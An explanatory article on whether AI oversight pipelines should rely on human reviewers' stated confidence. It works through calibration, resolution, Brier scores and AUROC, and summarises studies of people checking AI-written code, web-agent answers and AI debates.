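# Should oversight pipelines trust a human reviewer's stated confidence?

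## What can a reviewer's stated confidence tell an oversight pipeline?

In human oversight of AI, people check what AI systems produce, and their judgments affect what happens next, such as whether a customer receives an answer or which label a developer uses to train a model. An oversight pipeline is the procedure that determines who reviews each item, how many people review it, and what happens when they disagree. Many pipelines also ask reviewers how sure they are and act on the reply. Whether that is wise depends on what information the reply contains. Everyday talk of "good" or "bad" confidence conflates two properties that need separate treatment.

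For example, a company might run an AI model that answers technical questions. Reviewers read the answers one at a time and give each a *verdict* of correct or faulty. They also enter a *stated confidence*, a percentage for how likely they think the verdict is to be right. The company needs reviewers because, for most answers, nobody there knows the truth.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) comes close to this layout. The study's 420 participants, recruited online, answered questions from nine sources and rated their confidence each time on a slider from 0 ("completely unsure") to 100 ("completely certain"). For three of the sources, they read a transcript of an AI assistant at work and said whether its behaviour was suspicious, which is reviewing in the sense meant here. For the other six, they answered the questions themselves, which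 is a looser match.

### What a pipeline can do with the number

When several people review the same answer, the pipeline can weight their votes by stated confidence, so that a reviewer who says 95% counts for more than one who says 60%. The extreme version is the maximum-confidence rule, which adopts the verdict of whoever reports the highest confidence on that item.

When each answer has one reviewer, the obvious way to use stated confidence is to send low-confidence verdicts to a second person and accept the rest. The risk is that errors in the accepted verdicts go unnoticed. *Large Scale AI Grading of Handwritten Physics Assessments* (2026) reports figures on this risk, though for an AI grader's own confidence flags rather than a person's. In one exam with 1,898 question parts, 1,724 had a high-confidence flag and no request for review. Of those, 87 (about 5%) still differed from the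 official human score by more than one point. The flags were still useful, since in another exam the average gap from the official score was 6.0% on high-confidence parts and 17.0% on the others.

A pipeline may also have an AI judgment, for instance from a second model that grades the first one's answers. Routing means deciding for each item whether to use the human's judgment or the AI's. Xu and colleagues tried four routing rules, one of which used the human's answer only when the human's confidence was above one threshold and the AI's was below another.

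Finally, verdicts often become training data. The company can drop the labels that reviewers were unsure of, or keep them all and turn the confidence into a graded label. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026) describes an image classifier trained on graded labels. Skilled annotators gave the probability that a white blood cell was a "blast", an immature cell that can indicate cancer. Researchers corrected each annotator's numbers, averaged them per image, corrected the average, and trained the classifier on the result. The classifier was right about 94% of cells.

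Each of these uses has a very easy alternative, which is to ignore the reviewer's stated confidence. The company can count votes equally, pick items for a second look at random, and train on all the labels. It can also let either the human or the AI decide everything, whichever has the better record. Stated confidence is worth collecting only if using it gives better results than these alternatives.

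### Two reviewers

Suppose the company later manages to establish the truth for 100 verdicts from each of two reviewers.

Reviewer A stated 90% confidence on all 100 items and was right on 90. Reviewer B was right on 70. B stated 95% confidence on 50 items and got 45 of them right, then stated 80% on the other 50 and got 25 right.

*Calibration* is the agreement between stated confidence and accuracy. Verdicts given at 80% confidence should be right 80% of the time. A is perfectly calibrated. B is overconfident by 5 points at the higher confidence level and by 30 points at the lower one.

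*Resolution* is how well confidence separates right verdicts from wrong ones. Here the order reverses, and B does better than A. A has no resolution, because A gave the same 90% confidence to ten wrong verdicts and ninety right ones. B has a fair amount, because B gave 80% confidence to 25 of the 30 verdicts B got wrong. Psychologists often use "metacognitive sensitivity" for what forecasters call "resolution" or "discrimination". Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, distinguish it from metacognitive bias, a person's general tendency to report high or low confidence, and complain that researchers often conflate the two when they interpret data.

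The difference matters when the company can recheck only half of each reviewer's verdicts. If it rechecks the 50 that B marked 80%, it reaches 25 of B's 30 errors, compared with about 15 if it picked 50 at random. A gave every verdict the same confidence, so confidence can't guide the selection, and rechecking a random half will reach about 5 of A's 10 errors.

B's confidence only makes rechecking B's work more efficient, and doesn't make B the better reviewer. If rechecking fixes every error in the reopened items, both batches end up with about 95 right verdicts. If the company can reopen only 20 items from each batch, B's ends up with about 80 right verdicts and A's with about 92.

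### Scoring the number

The standard score for probabilities is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the verdict was right, 0 if wrong), so lower scores are better.

A's Brier score is 0.090 and B's is 0.216. B's score looks bad because a reviewer with the same accuracy who always said 70% would do better, scoring 0.210. Going by the Brier score alone, the company should discard B's stated confidence and record B's hit rate instead.

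Splitting the score into parts shows why that would be a mistake. The derivation is short. At a given confidence level, let *p* be the stated probability, *q* the share of verdicts that were in fact right, and *w* the share of all items at that level. A fraction *q* of these verdicts each contribute (1 − *p*)² and the rest each contribute *p*². A little algebra turns the average into

(*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

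The first piece is the gap between what the reviewer said and how often the reviewer was right. The second is the unpredictability left over within the level. Now average over all levels, and write *a* for the reviewer's overall accuracy. The leftover piece equals *a*(1 − *a*) minus the spread of the *q*'s around *a*, which gives

Brier score = Σ*w*(*p* − *q*)² − Σ*w*(*q* − *a*)² + *a*(1 − *a*).

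The Brier score equals reliability minus resolution plus uncertainty. The name "reliability" is misleading, since a high value means bad calibration. Uncertainty depends only on the reviewer's accuracy, and it equals the score a reviewer would get by always stating that accuracy as their confidence. It accounts for most of the difference between A's 0.090 and B's 0.216, so we can learn little about whose confidence is more informative by comparing two people's Brier scores.

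Two other common measures are expected calibration error (ECE) and the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). ECE is the average absolute gap between stated confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of items at each confidence level. Half of B's verdicts are at a level with a 5-point gap and half at a level with a 30-point gap, so B's ECE is 17.5 points, or 0.175. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right verdict has higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 means that confidence does no better than chance at ranking right verdicts above wrong ones. B's 70 right and 30 wrong verdicts make 2,100 pairs. The right verdict has higher confidence in 1,125 of them and ties in 850, so B's AUROC is about 0.74.

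| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B, as stated | Reviewer B, recalibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% | 70% | 70% |
| Reliability (lower is better) | 0 | 0.046 | 0 |
| Resolution (higher is better) | 0 | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| Uncertainty | 0.090 | 0.210 | 0.210 |
| Brier score | 0.090 | 0.216 | 0.170 |
| ECE | 0 | 0.175 | 0 |
| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.74 |

*Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) gives a rule of thumb that a useful forecast has more resolution than reliability, because otherwise it scores no better than always forecasting the base rate. B narrowly fails this rule, with a resolution of 0.040 and a reliability of 0.046. ECE does not measure resolution, so a reviewer can bring it to zero by stating the base rate every time, as A does.

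Some studies ask for the probability that the item is faulty instead of confidence in the verdict, which changes what resolution and AUROC measure. "20% likely to be faulty" and "correct, and I'm 80% sure" are the same statement and earn the same Brier score, but the score splits differently into its components. Suppose half of the answers A reads are faulty, and A errs equally often on faulty and correct ones. When A's reports are rewritten as probabilities of a fault, they become 90% and 10%. Resolution rises from 0 to 0.16 and AUROC from 0.5 to 0.9, although A's judgments are the same. The figures now measure A's ability to tell faulty answers from correct ones, and no longer measure whether A's confidence picks out A's own mistakes. Li and Steyvers (2025) similarly warn in *Beyond Accuracy* that the version of AUROC common in machine learning separates positive from negative labels, while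 the version needed here separates correct from incorrect decisions.

### What recalibration repairs

*Recalibration* replaces a stated confidence with the accuracy observed on past items at that confidence level. B's "95%" becomes 90% and "80%" becomes 50%. This reduces the reliability term to zero and the Brier score from 0.216 to 0.170, below the constant reviewer's 0.210.

Reviewers don't have to state their confidence as a percentage. In *The Importance of Metacognitive Sensitivity in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Li and Steyvers worked with 145 people who had labelled distorted photographs and rated their confidence as low, medium or high. They replaced each rating with the person's accuracy at that rating. A slider like the one in Xu and colleagues' study needs the same treatment, because a reviewer who chooses 50, labelled "somewhat confident", isn't claiming to be right half the time.

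Recalibration cannot add resolution. It replaces each stated confidence with a corrected one, so two verdicts with the same stated confidence get the same corrected confidence. A's ninety right verdicts and ten wrong ones were all stated at 90%, and they all stay at 90% after recalibration. In the formula, resolution depends on *q*, *w* and *a*, not on the stated number *p*. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence levels, which recalibration normally preserves. The exception is a reviewer who is right more often at "60%" than at "90%". Replacing each level with its observed accuracy then corrects the misleading order, using information the stated levels already contained.

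Xu and colleagues fitted a rising curve from stated confidence to accuracy on 40% of the items and tested it on the other 60%. For each item, they used the majority answer and the average confidence of the people who gave it. ECE fell from 0.158 to 0.038, but the Brier score fell only from 0.253 to 0.222. The majority was right on 49.9% of these items, and always saying 50% would have scored 0.250. The raw confidence was therefore slightly worse than a constant 50%, and the adjusted confidence was better than the constant by about 0.03. Poor calibration had been the bigger fault and the easier one to fix, and the adjusted confidence had only modest resolution.

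GPT-5-mini, the OpenAI model tested in the same study, is a clearer example. On the transcripts that might contain deception, the researchers tried 19 raw measures of the model's confidence and 20 recalibrated ones, and AUROC stayed near 0.50 for all of them. Recalibration lowered ECE from around 0.25 to around 0.05 and the Brier score from around 0.24 to 0.18, but it left the model like Reviewer A, with confidence that roughly matched its overall accuracy and didn't separate its right answers from its wrong ones. The model was right on 76.8% of the items, so stating 77% confidence every time would also give a Brier score of about 0.18.

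Li and Steyvers say in *Beyond Accuracy* that improving an AI system's resolution typically requires changes to its architecture or training. Improving people's resolution would presumably require better training or working conditions, and the experiment in *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* suggests that training, too, improves calibration before resolution. Three hundred novices judged the probability that a cell was a blast, before and after a practice round in which they saw an AI's predictions. One group saw overly cautious probabilities, another saw the same probabilities corrected to match the AI's accuracy, and a third saw only classifications. Only the group shown the cautious probabilities became better calibrated, with its reliability term falling from 0.063 to 0.041. Its resolution rose by 0.010, which was not credibly more than in the other groups. These participants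 had become less certain overall without learning which cells warranted less certainty. Judging cell images for an hour is very different from reviewing AI answers, and the participants gave probabilities about the cell, not about whether their own verdict was correct. Still, teaching people to be less confident in general seems much easier than teaching them to recognize where they are wrong.

Recalibration also needs enough past items with known answers. B's 50% accuracy at the "80%" level is based on 50 verdicts, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 64%. Recalibration also assumes that B will keep using the scale in the same way.

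### Which use needs which property

Ranking a single reviewer's items requires only resolution. When the company reopens the less confident half of B's verdicts, it makes no difference whether the labels read 95% and 80%, 90% and 50%, or "sure" and "unsure". The same holds for filtering one reviewer's training labels. Keeping only the more confident half of B's labels leaves 50 that are 90% right, instead of 100 that are 70% right, though a drawback is that the remaining items may be mostly easy ones. Graded labels require more, because the stated confidence is itself used in training and so has to match how often the reviewer is right.

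Comparing reviewers also requires a common scale. Suppose a cautious Reviewer C always says 60% and is right 95% of the time. If B and C disagree on an item where B says 80%, the maximum-confidence rule selects B's verdict, even though B is right on only half of such items. A shared queue for second looks has the same problem if it is ranked by raw confidence, because all of C's verdicts are rechecked before any of B's. Recalibration fixes both problems by changing C's 60% to 95% and B's 80% to 50%.

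But C's confidence has no resolution, so after recalibration it is just C's track record, which the company could have had without asking how confident C was. So when recalibrated confidence improves a vote, some of the gain may come from knowing which reviewers are generally accurate, and only the rest from what they say about particular items.

Routing between a human and an AI needs both properties. Suppose an AI grader is right on 75% of items in each half of B's batch. B's stated confidences of 95% and 80% both exceed 75%, so without recalibration B decides everything and the pipeline is right 70% of the time, less often than the AI alone. After recalibration, B decides the half where B is right 90% of the time and the AI decides the rest, for a total of 82.5%. With A in B's place, the rule would send every item to the same grader, whatever the calibration, so the pipeline would match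 either A alone or the AI alone.

Two sets of judgments with the same calibration and resolution can still differ in value. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* compares two perfectly calibrated judges. The first says 50% on two thirds of the items and either 0% or 100% on the rest. The second says about 21% on half of the items and 79% on the other half. Both have a resolution of exactly 1/12. If acting is worthwhile whenever the probability exceeds 25%, the first judge is worth more (0.292 against 0.269 in the paper's units). If acting is worthwhile only above 50%, the second is worth more (0.144 against 0.083). In an oversight pipeline, the threshold depends on the burden of a second look and the harm from a missed fault, so two companies could reasonably prefer different reviewers even when the reviewers have the same calibration and resolution.

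### When confidence only tracks the type of task

AUROC only partly isolates resolution from other factors, though it is popular because it seems to do so fully. Fleming and Lau point out that it rises with accuracy, so the same person will look more self-aware on an easy task than on a hard one. Rahnev (2025), in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, measured this effect using data from existing experiments on simple two-choice tasks. AUROC was on average 2.29 standard deviations higher in the easiest conditions than in the hardest, where researchers usually call a difference of 0.8 large. It also rose by 0.51 standard deviations when Rahnev recoded the same ratings to be more confident overall, although in theory this shouldn't affect it. A reviewer who gets easy items can therefore get a higher AUROC than a colleague with equal insight and harder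 items.

Mixing types of task causes a different problem. Suppose that Reviewer B's 50 items at 95% were all short factual answers, and the 50 at 80% were all long proofs. B's AUROC is still 0.74, but within each type every verdict has the same confidence, so the AUROC is exactly 0.5. B's confidence only distinguishes factual answers from proofs. The company already knew which items were proofs, and could have sent them all for a second look without asking B for a confidence rating.

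The same problem arises in research on AI agents. In *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026) studied programs that try to predict whether an agent's attempt at a task will fail. In their opening example, an agent makes ten attempts at each of two programming tasks, solving one task nine times and the other once. A predictor that ignores the attempts and assigns each task its failure rate reaches an AUROC of 0.900 over all twenty attempts, but 0.500, no better than chance, within either task. On a full benchmark, the same method reached up to 0.945 overall and again 0.500 within tasks.

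The same arithmetic applies whenever AUROC, which is calculated over pairs, is pooled across problems. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) writes the pooled figure as a weighted average of the AUROC within problems and the AUROC between them. In a large pool, nearly all pairs are between problems. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) tested one measure of language models' certainty and found an AUROC of 0.583 for pairs of attempts at the same question and 0.801 for pairs from different questions. The pooled figure was 0.799 because about 99% of the pairs came from different questions. *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (2026) notes that pooling can also reverse a comparison, making the confidence measure that is better on every type of task look worse overall.

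These studies concern machines, and their strictest test, which uses repeated attempts at the same question, is too demanding for a human reviewer. A reviewer who senses that one proof is harder to check than the last helps the pipeline choose what to recheck, even if that sense reflects only difficulty. The fair comparison is within groups the pipeline can already identify, such as answers on the same subject, of similar length or from the same model. Stated confidence that only reflects differences between those groups is accurate but adds no new information.

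A reviewer's stated confidence can be redundant when a pipeline already knows what kind of question the reviewer was given. In Xu and colleagues' benchmark, the kind of question predicted people's mistakes better than their confidence did. The tasks varied widely in difficulty. The human majority was right on 12.5% of the items from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions, and on 83.3% of the transcripts from one of the deception sets. Using the accuracy of each of the eight test sets as the confidence for every item in it would give a Brier score of about 0.206 (lower is better). The participants' own confidence, after recalibration, scored 0.222. The comparison slightly favors the test-set labels, because their accuracies come from the same items being scored, while the researchers fitted their recalibration on separate ones. It also doesn't show whether confidence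 would add anything to the labels.

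## Are people more confident when they are right about AI work?

Programmers who checked AI-written code were about as confident in their wrong verdicts as in their right ones. Confidence was a somewhat better guide among people who judged arguments between AI systems. The verdicts they were most confident in were right more often than the rest, though not as often as they believed. Researchers seldom calculate an AUROC for people in these roles, and many report only the average confidence for right and wrong verdicts. A gap between the two averages is a sign of resolution. But ratings on a five- or seven-point scale are of little use for measuring calibration, because they aren't probabilities.

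### Checking AI-written code

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to supervise a coding agent on six short Python tasks. Participants could read, edit or run the agent's code, or question the agent, before handing the code over. The code was correct on two of the tasks. On two others it had a visible failure, which made the automatic checks fail. On the remaining two it had a silent defect, meaning that it was wrong but passed the checks. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functionality.

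After each task, participants rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that their final solution met all the requirements. The rating applied to the code they submitted, including any repairs, so it amounts to confidence in their own judgment that the code was correct.

Participants readily noticed the visible failures, and they couldn't move on until the checks passed. They found and fixed only 28 of 71 silent defects (39%), with large differences between tasks.

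| Task | Silent defect | Fixed by | Average confidence (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicts | Merged back-to-back classes into one | 1 of 12 | 4.08 |
| Attendance | Dropped members who attended a second class | 3 of 12 | 4.08 |
| Equipment | Kept a machine's first status reading, not its latest | 4 of 12 | 4.00 |
| Waitlist | Kept the request listed first, not the earliest one | 5 of 11 | 4.27 |
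| Tags | Treated "HIIT" and "hiit" as different tags | 6 of 12 | 3.83 |
| Billing | Ignored refunds | 9 of 12 | 4.50 |

The share of participants who fixed the defect ranged from 8% to 75%, while average confidence stayed between 3.83 and 4.50. Billing had both the highest share of fixes and the highest confidence, so participants may have had some sense that they had done well there. But they were more confident after Conflicts, where eleven of the twelve missed the defect, than after Tags, where half fixed it.

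People were slightly more confident about defects they fixed than about defects they missed. In the first of two rounds, average confidence was 4.30 for fixed defects and 4.12 for missed ones. In the second round, it was 4.22 and 3.94. The gap over both rounds was about 0.2 points. If individual ratings typically fell about a point from the average, that gap would mean an AUROC of roughly 0.56, barely above the 0.5 of an uninformative rating.

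Participants rated their confidence 4 or 5 on 34 of the 43 defects they missed, which are the cases where a warning would be most useful to a pipeline. Even if they gave equally high ratings on all 28 tasks where they fixed the defect, fewer than half of the tasks they handed over confidently (28 of 62) contained working code. Confident reviewers would probably be right more often in practice, because all these tasks began with a defect and much AI work does not. Dissanayake and colleagues report confidence only for the silent-defect tasks, so it is unclear whether participants felt surer about code that was correct from the start.

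Participants' confidence barely changed after feedback, even though their work improved. Between rounds, they saw how their first three solutions had fared. The share of silent defects they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%, while their average confidence on tasks with these defects went from 4.17 to 4.09.

Participants also rated how thoroughly they had checked the agent's suggestions, and these ratings were more informative than their confidence ratings, averaging 4.14 for fixed defects and 3.49 for missed ones. The sixteen people who fixed one silent defect and missed the other rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough on the one they fixed. The ratings are consistent with the time participants spent, which averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they recognized the defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it. Some of this difference may come from the repair itself, since someone who finds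 a bug has to spend time fixing it and will then remember the task as one they checked thoroughly. A thoroughness rating might therefore be less useful in a pipeline where reviewers only give verdicts.

Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, studied a task with no repairs. An assertion is a line of code that automatically tests whether a function's result meets a required condition. Eighty-six Python programmers each reviewed ten assertions written by language models, balanced between correct and incorrect ones. They judged whether each assertion correctly described what the function did and rated their confidence in each judgment from 0 to 5.

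The programmers accepted 73.9% of the correct assertions but rejected only 49.0% of the incorrect ones. For one function, which returned the items that two lists have in common, 92% of the programmers who saw the correct assertion accepted it, but only 10% of those who saw the incorrect one rejected it. The incorrect assertion fails on some lists that contain duplicates.

The reviewers' confidence was almost the same whether their verdicts were right or wrong. Kaufman and colleagues compared average confidence in four groups: correct assertions accepted and rejected, and incorrect assertions accepted and rejected. All four averages were between 3.98 and 4.14. With about 700 verdicts, a large difference would probably have been detected.

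The title calls these programmers overconfident, which is plausible but hard to establish from a rating scale, because nobody knows what accuracy a programmer has in mind when choosing a 4. About 61% of their verdicts were right. The bigger problem for a pipeline is that their ratings barely separate right verdicts from wrong ones. As with Reviewer A, recalibration would give nearly every verdict the same figure, here about 61%.

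In one comparison, confidence and accuracy moved in opposite directions. Some assertions came with a plain-English comment that left out one of the code's conditions. Programmers who saw such a comment were more confident than those who saw no comment (4.25 against 3.99) but were right less often (54.3% against 62.7%). The difference in confidence was statistically significant. The difference in accuracy was not, although accuracy was significantly lower with incomplete comments than with exact ones. A pipeline that rechecked the least confident verdicts first would tend to start with the uncommented assertions, which is probably the wrong order.

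### Checking a web agent's answers

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies with Magentic-UI, a Microsoft Research agent that uses a web browser on a person's behalf. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

In the first study, participants supervised the agent while it worked. One task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes, and ten of the twelve completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In the second study, participants checked finished answers using three different summaries of the agent's work. They recognized 39% to 65% of the wrong answers, depending on the summary. The researchers collected confidence ratings only in the third study.

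In that study, each of 12 new participants checked eight finished answers, half of them wrong. For four answers, they used a display like Magentic-UI's existing one, which lists the agent's steps. For the other four, they used a new interface that also listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. They judged whether each answer was correct, then rated their confidence in that verdict from 1 to 7. The paper's introduction describes this rating as confidence in the agent's correctness. That is accurate when a participant accepts the agent's answer, but a participant who confidently rejects it has high confidence in the verdict and low confidence in the agent.

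The results use Hedges' *g*, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread of individual scores), with a small correction for sample size. For example, participants who accepted a wrong answer had an average confidence of 3.64 with the existing display and 4.82 with the new interface, a difference of 1.18 points. The standard deviation of individual ratings in these two groups was about 1.35, so the ratio is 0.88, which the correction reduces to 0.85. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

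With the new interface, participants who found an error did so faster, in 230 seconds on average instead of 271 (*g* = −0.65). Accuracy hardly changed, with 37 of 48 verdicts right instead of 35 (*g* = 0.18). The reported percentages and averages also make it possible to work out how many verdicts fell into each group:

| | Existing display: verdicts (average confidence) | New interface: verdicts (average confidence) |
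|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer, rejected | 13 (3.54) | 13 (4.23) |
| Wrong answer, accepted | 11 (3.64) | 11 (4.82) |
| Correct answer, accepted | 22 (5.05) | 24 (4.71) |
| Correct answer, rejected | 2 (1.50) | 0 |

Participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either interface, but their confidence was less useful with the new one. With the existing interface, confidence averaged 4.49 for right verdicts and 3.31 for wrong ones. With the new interface, the averages were 4.54 and 4.82, so participants were slightly more confident when they were wrong. The gap with the existing interface came entirely from the correct answers, which participants accepted with high confidence and rejected hesitantly. On wrong answers, they were about equally confident whether they caught the error or missed it.

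With only twelve participants, the study can't settle much of this. The 95% confidence interval for the effect on the confidence of people who missed errors runs from 0.01 to 1.88, or from almost no effect to a very large one. The estimate rests on 11 verdicts with each interface, so one or two people who habitually give high ratings could account for a good part of it. The interval for accuracy runs from −0.52 to 0.94, so the new interface could have made people moderately less accurate or much more accurate. Even the gain in speed is uncertain, with an interval from −1.54 to 0.12. By the usual standards, a study would need roughly 240 people to have a good chance of detecting an effect as small as 0.18. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues acknowledge the low statistical power and report effect sizes and intervals for that reason. Their result is best taken as a reason for companies to check,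 whenever they change a review interface, whether reviewers' confidence still means what it did before.

### Judging arguments between AI systems

Some researchers hope that debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers, could let people judge AI claims they can't check themselves. Debate experiments usually include a comparison in which the judge hears a single adviser, who argues for the wrong answer half of the time. The task differs a little from ordinary review, because judges choose between two given answers after hearing arguments written to persuade them. In many of these experiments, judges stated their confidence on a scale that allows at least a rough test of calibration.

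*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) describes experiments in which 19 people took turns as judges and debaters. The questions were about science-fiction stories that only the debaters could read. In the main comparison, skilled human debaters stood in for future AI systems. Judges gave a probability for each of the two answers and learned the correct one after every session.

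Judges were right 84% of the time after hearing two debaters and 74% after hearing one adviser. They were also better calibrated after a debate, with an ECE (the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy) of 0.11 against 0.17. When their confidence was below 90%, judges tended to be underconfident after a debate and overconfident after hearing one adviser. Between 90% and 100%, they were overconfident in every version of the experiment, including those in which GPT-4 did the arguing. With GPT-4, hearing two sides instead of one made almost no difference to ECE (0.16 against 0.17).

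Judgments made with very high confidence were also only slightly more accurate than average. After human debates, judgments with at least 95% confidence were right 88% of the time, compared with 84% for all judgments. A company that accepted only these high-confidence judgments would avoid few errors.

The scoring rule in this experiment penalized confident errors much more heavily than the Brier score does. A judge's score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer, minus a small penalty for each extra round. Before that penalty, always saying 50% scores −1, giving the correct answer 10% scores −3.3, and giving it 1% scores −6.6.

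Judges who heard one human adviser scored −1.24 on average, or about −1.04 at best without the penalty. Although they were right 74% of the time, they did no better than if they had said 50% every time. Saying 74% every time would have scored −0.83. Judges who heard two human debaters scored about −0.76 without the penalty. That is better than saying 50% every time, but worse than the −0.63 they would have scored by always saying 84%, their actual accuracy. The judges didn't know these accuracy rates in advance, but people running a pipeline can measure them by testing their reviewers. Using the measured rates would then have worked better than using the judges' stated probabilities, unless someone recalibrated those probabilities first.

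Later experiments used real AI debaters and a broader range of people as judges. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, by Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), 68 people judged factual claims about COVID-19 after questioning either two GPT-4o debaters or one GPT-4o adviser. Half held mainstream views about the disease and half were sceptical. They called each claim true or false and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. They were right 70.1% of the time after debates and 60.0% of the time with one adviser, across 448 sessions of each kind.

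As in 2023, judges were overconfident in both conditions, especially above 80%, and they were better calibrated after debates. The Brier score (lower is better) was 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after hearing one adviser. Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to calibration, but part of it comes from the judges' higher accuracy after debates. Stating 70% every time would have scored 0.210 after debates, and stating 60% every time would have scored 0.240 after hearing one adviser. The judges' own confidence scored worse than this by 0.021 after debates and 0.095 after hearing one adviser, so most of the difference did come from the quality of the confidence ratings. Whether the judges' confidence still helped distinguish right answers from wrong ones, despite being miscalibrated, can't be determined from the two Brier scores alone.

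*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence on that point. Across five experiments, 507 people chose between two statements about a scientific or technological subject, such as supersonic flight, and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. They then either read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 or questioned a single copy, and in most experiments they judged the same statements again. About half began with a false belief about the subject, which kept initial accuracy low.

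The single adviser made people more confident but not more accurate. Average confidence among those 80 participants rose from 57% to 73%, while accuracy went from 51% to 49%. In the basic debate experiment, with 92 participants, confidence rose from 58% to 68% and accuracy from 41% to 58%. Taking the ratings as percentages, the gap between average confidence and accuracy shrank from 17 points to 10 after a debate, and grew from 6 to 25 after talking to one adviser. In another experiment, after the judges discussed their verdicts in small groups, their average confidence rose from 66% to 71%, but their accuracy stayed at about 62%.

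Looking things up can have a similar effect to hearing one adviser. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave people long answers from GPT-4 and let them research the subject online. Participants became more confident in the answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong. This was confidence in the AI's answer, not in their own verdict. Because the finding concerns a change in average confidence, it doesn't show whether research helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, which would require confidence to rise more for the right answers.

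Carro and colleagues also tested confidence as a pipeline might use it, by keeping only judgments at or above a confidence threshold. Among people who had read a debate, 61.3% of all judgments were right, compared with 74.0% of those with confidence of at least 75 and 75.0% of those with confidence of at least 85. Judgments with confidence of at least 85 made up 27.6% of the total, so the rest were right about 56% of the time.

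This resolution is real but limited. Splitting judgments into "sure" and "unsure" at a confidence of 85 gives an AUROC of about 0.58, compared with 0.74 for the imaginary Reviewer B. Splitting at 75 would do somewhat better, since it counts more judgments as "sure" at almost the same accuracy. People who put their confidence at 85 or higher were also poorly calibrated, since they were right only three times in four.

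Most of these participants judged a single debate, so comparing sure verdicts with unsure ones mostly meant comparing different people on different questions. Confident judges may have known more about science or drawn an easier question. A pipeline might still be able to use the link between confidence and accuracy, particularly when it has no records on its reviewers. But a company that wants to choose which of one reviewer's verdicts to recheck needs that reviewer to be less confident when wrong. The experiment by Kaufman and colleagues comes closer to testing this, because each programmer judged ten assertions and the analysis accounted for differences between programmers and between assertions. It found no significant link between a programmer's confidence and whether the verdict was right.

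## Why are reviewers sometimes most confident when they are wrong?

The programmers in Kaufman and colleagues' experiment were about equally confident in their right and wrong verdicts. Such ratings do little harm beyond taking up reviewers' time. It is worse when the people who get an item wrong are surer than those who get it right, because a pipeline that rechecks low-confidence verdicts will then tend to recheck the correct ones and miss the errors. To explain when this happens, Koriat (2015) proposes in *When Two Heads Are Better Than One* that a person's confidence in an answer depends on how many other people would give the same answer, and so tracks the truth only on questions that most people get right.

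### Why the common answer feels certain

Koriat's self-consistency model applies to choices between two answers, such as "correct" and "faulty". A person thinks of a handful of considerations, each favoring one answer, and chooses the answer that most of them favor. The person can't compare that answer with the truth. Their confidence depends instead on how far the considerations agree, so five out of five feels surer than three out of five.

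In the model, people with similar experience also share one pool of considerations, and each person samples a different few. If most of the pool favors one answer, most people will choose it, and many of them will have drawn a sample that strongly favors it. Someone who chooses the other answer must have drawn an unusual sample, usually a closely divided one. People who choose the common answer therefore tend to be more confident, whether or not it is right.

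For example, suppose 70% of the considerations about an AI's answer suggest it is correct, and each reviewer draws five at random. About 84% of reviewers will judge the answer correct, and on average 77% of their considerations will agree with that verdict. The other 16% will judge it faulty, with average agreement of 64%. If confidence matches agreement and the answer is correct, the AUROC across reviewers is 0.74. If the answer is faulty, the reviewers' considerations and confidence are the same, but the AUROC is 0.26. A value below 0.5 means wrong verdicts tend to come with more confidence than right ones.

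The maximum-confidence rule magnifies whichever tendency the reviewers already have. With two of these reviewers, and a coin flip to settle ties, the rule returns "correct" 90% of the time. Going from one reviewer to two therefore raises accuracy from 84% to 90% when the answer is correct, but lowers it from 16% to 10% when the answer is faulty.

### Lines and cities

Koriat tested these predictions in two experiments, each with 80 students at the University of Haifa. In the first, students judged which of two irregular lines was longer. In the second, they judged statements about geography, some of which were likely to fool most people. For example, "Lima, Peru is west of Miami, Florida" is false but seems true to anyone who pictures South America directly below North America. Students first answered alone and rated their confidence from 50 to 100. Then they discussed the item with a partner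 and gave a joint answer.

The table shows the link between confidence and accuracy as a gamma correlation, which compares a person's confidence in their right answers with their confidence in their wrong ones. It is +1 if the person was always more confident in the right answers and −1 if they were always more confident in the wrong ones.

| | Items most people got right | Items most people got wrong |
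|---|---|---|
| Lines: accuracy alone | 81.9% | 33.4% |
| Lines: gamma | +0.27 | −0.13 |
| Geography: accuracy alone | 79.5% | 34.1% |
| Geography: gamma | +0.27 | −0.28 |
| Both experiments: average accuracy of the two partners | 80.7% | 33.8% |
| Both experiments: accuracy of the more confident partner | 84.0% | 30.8% |

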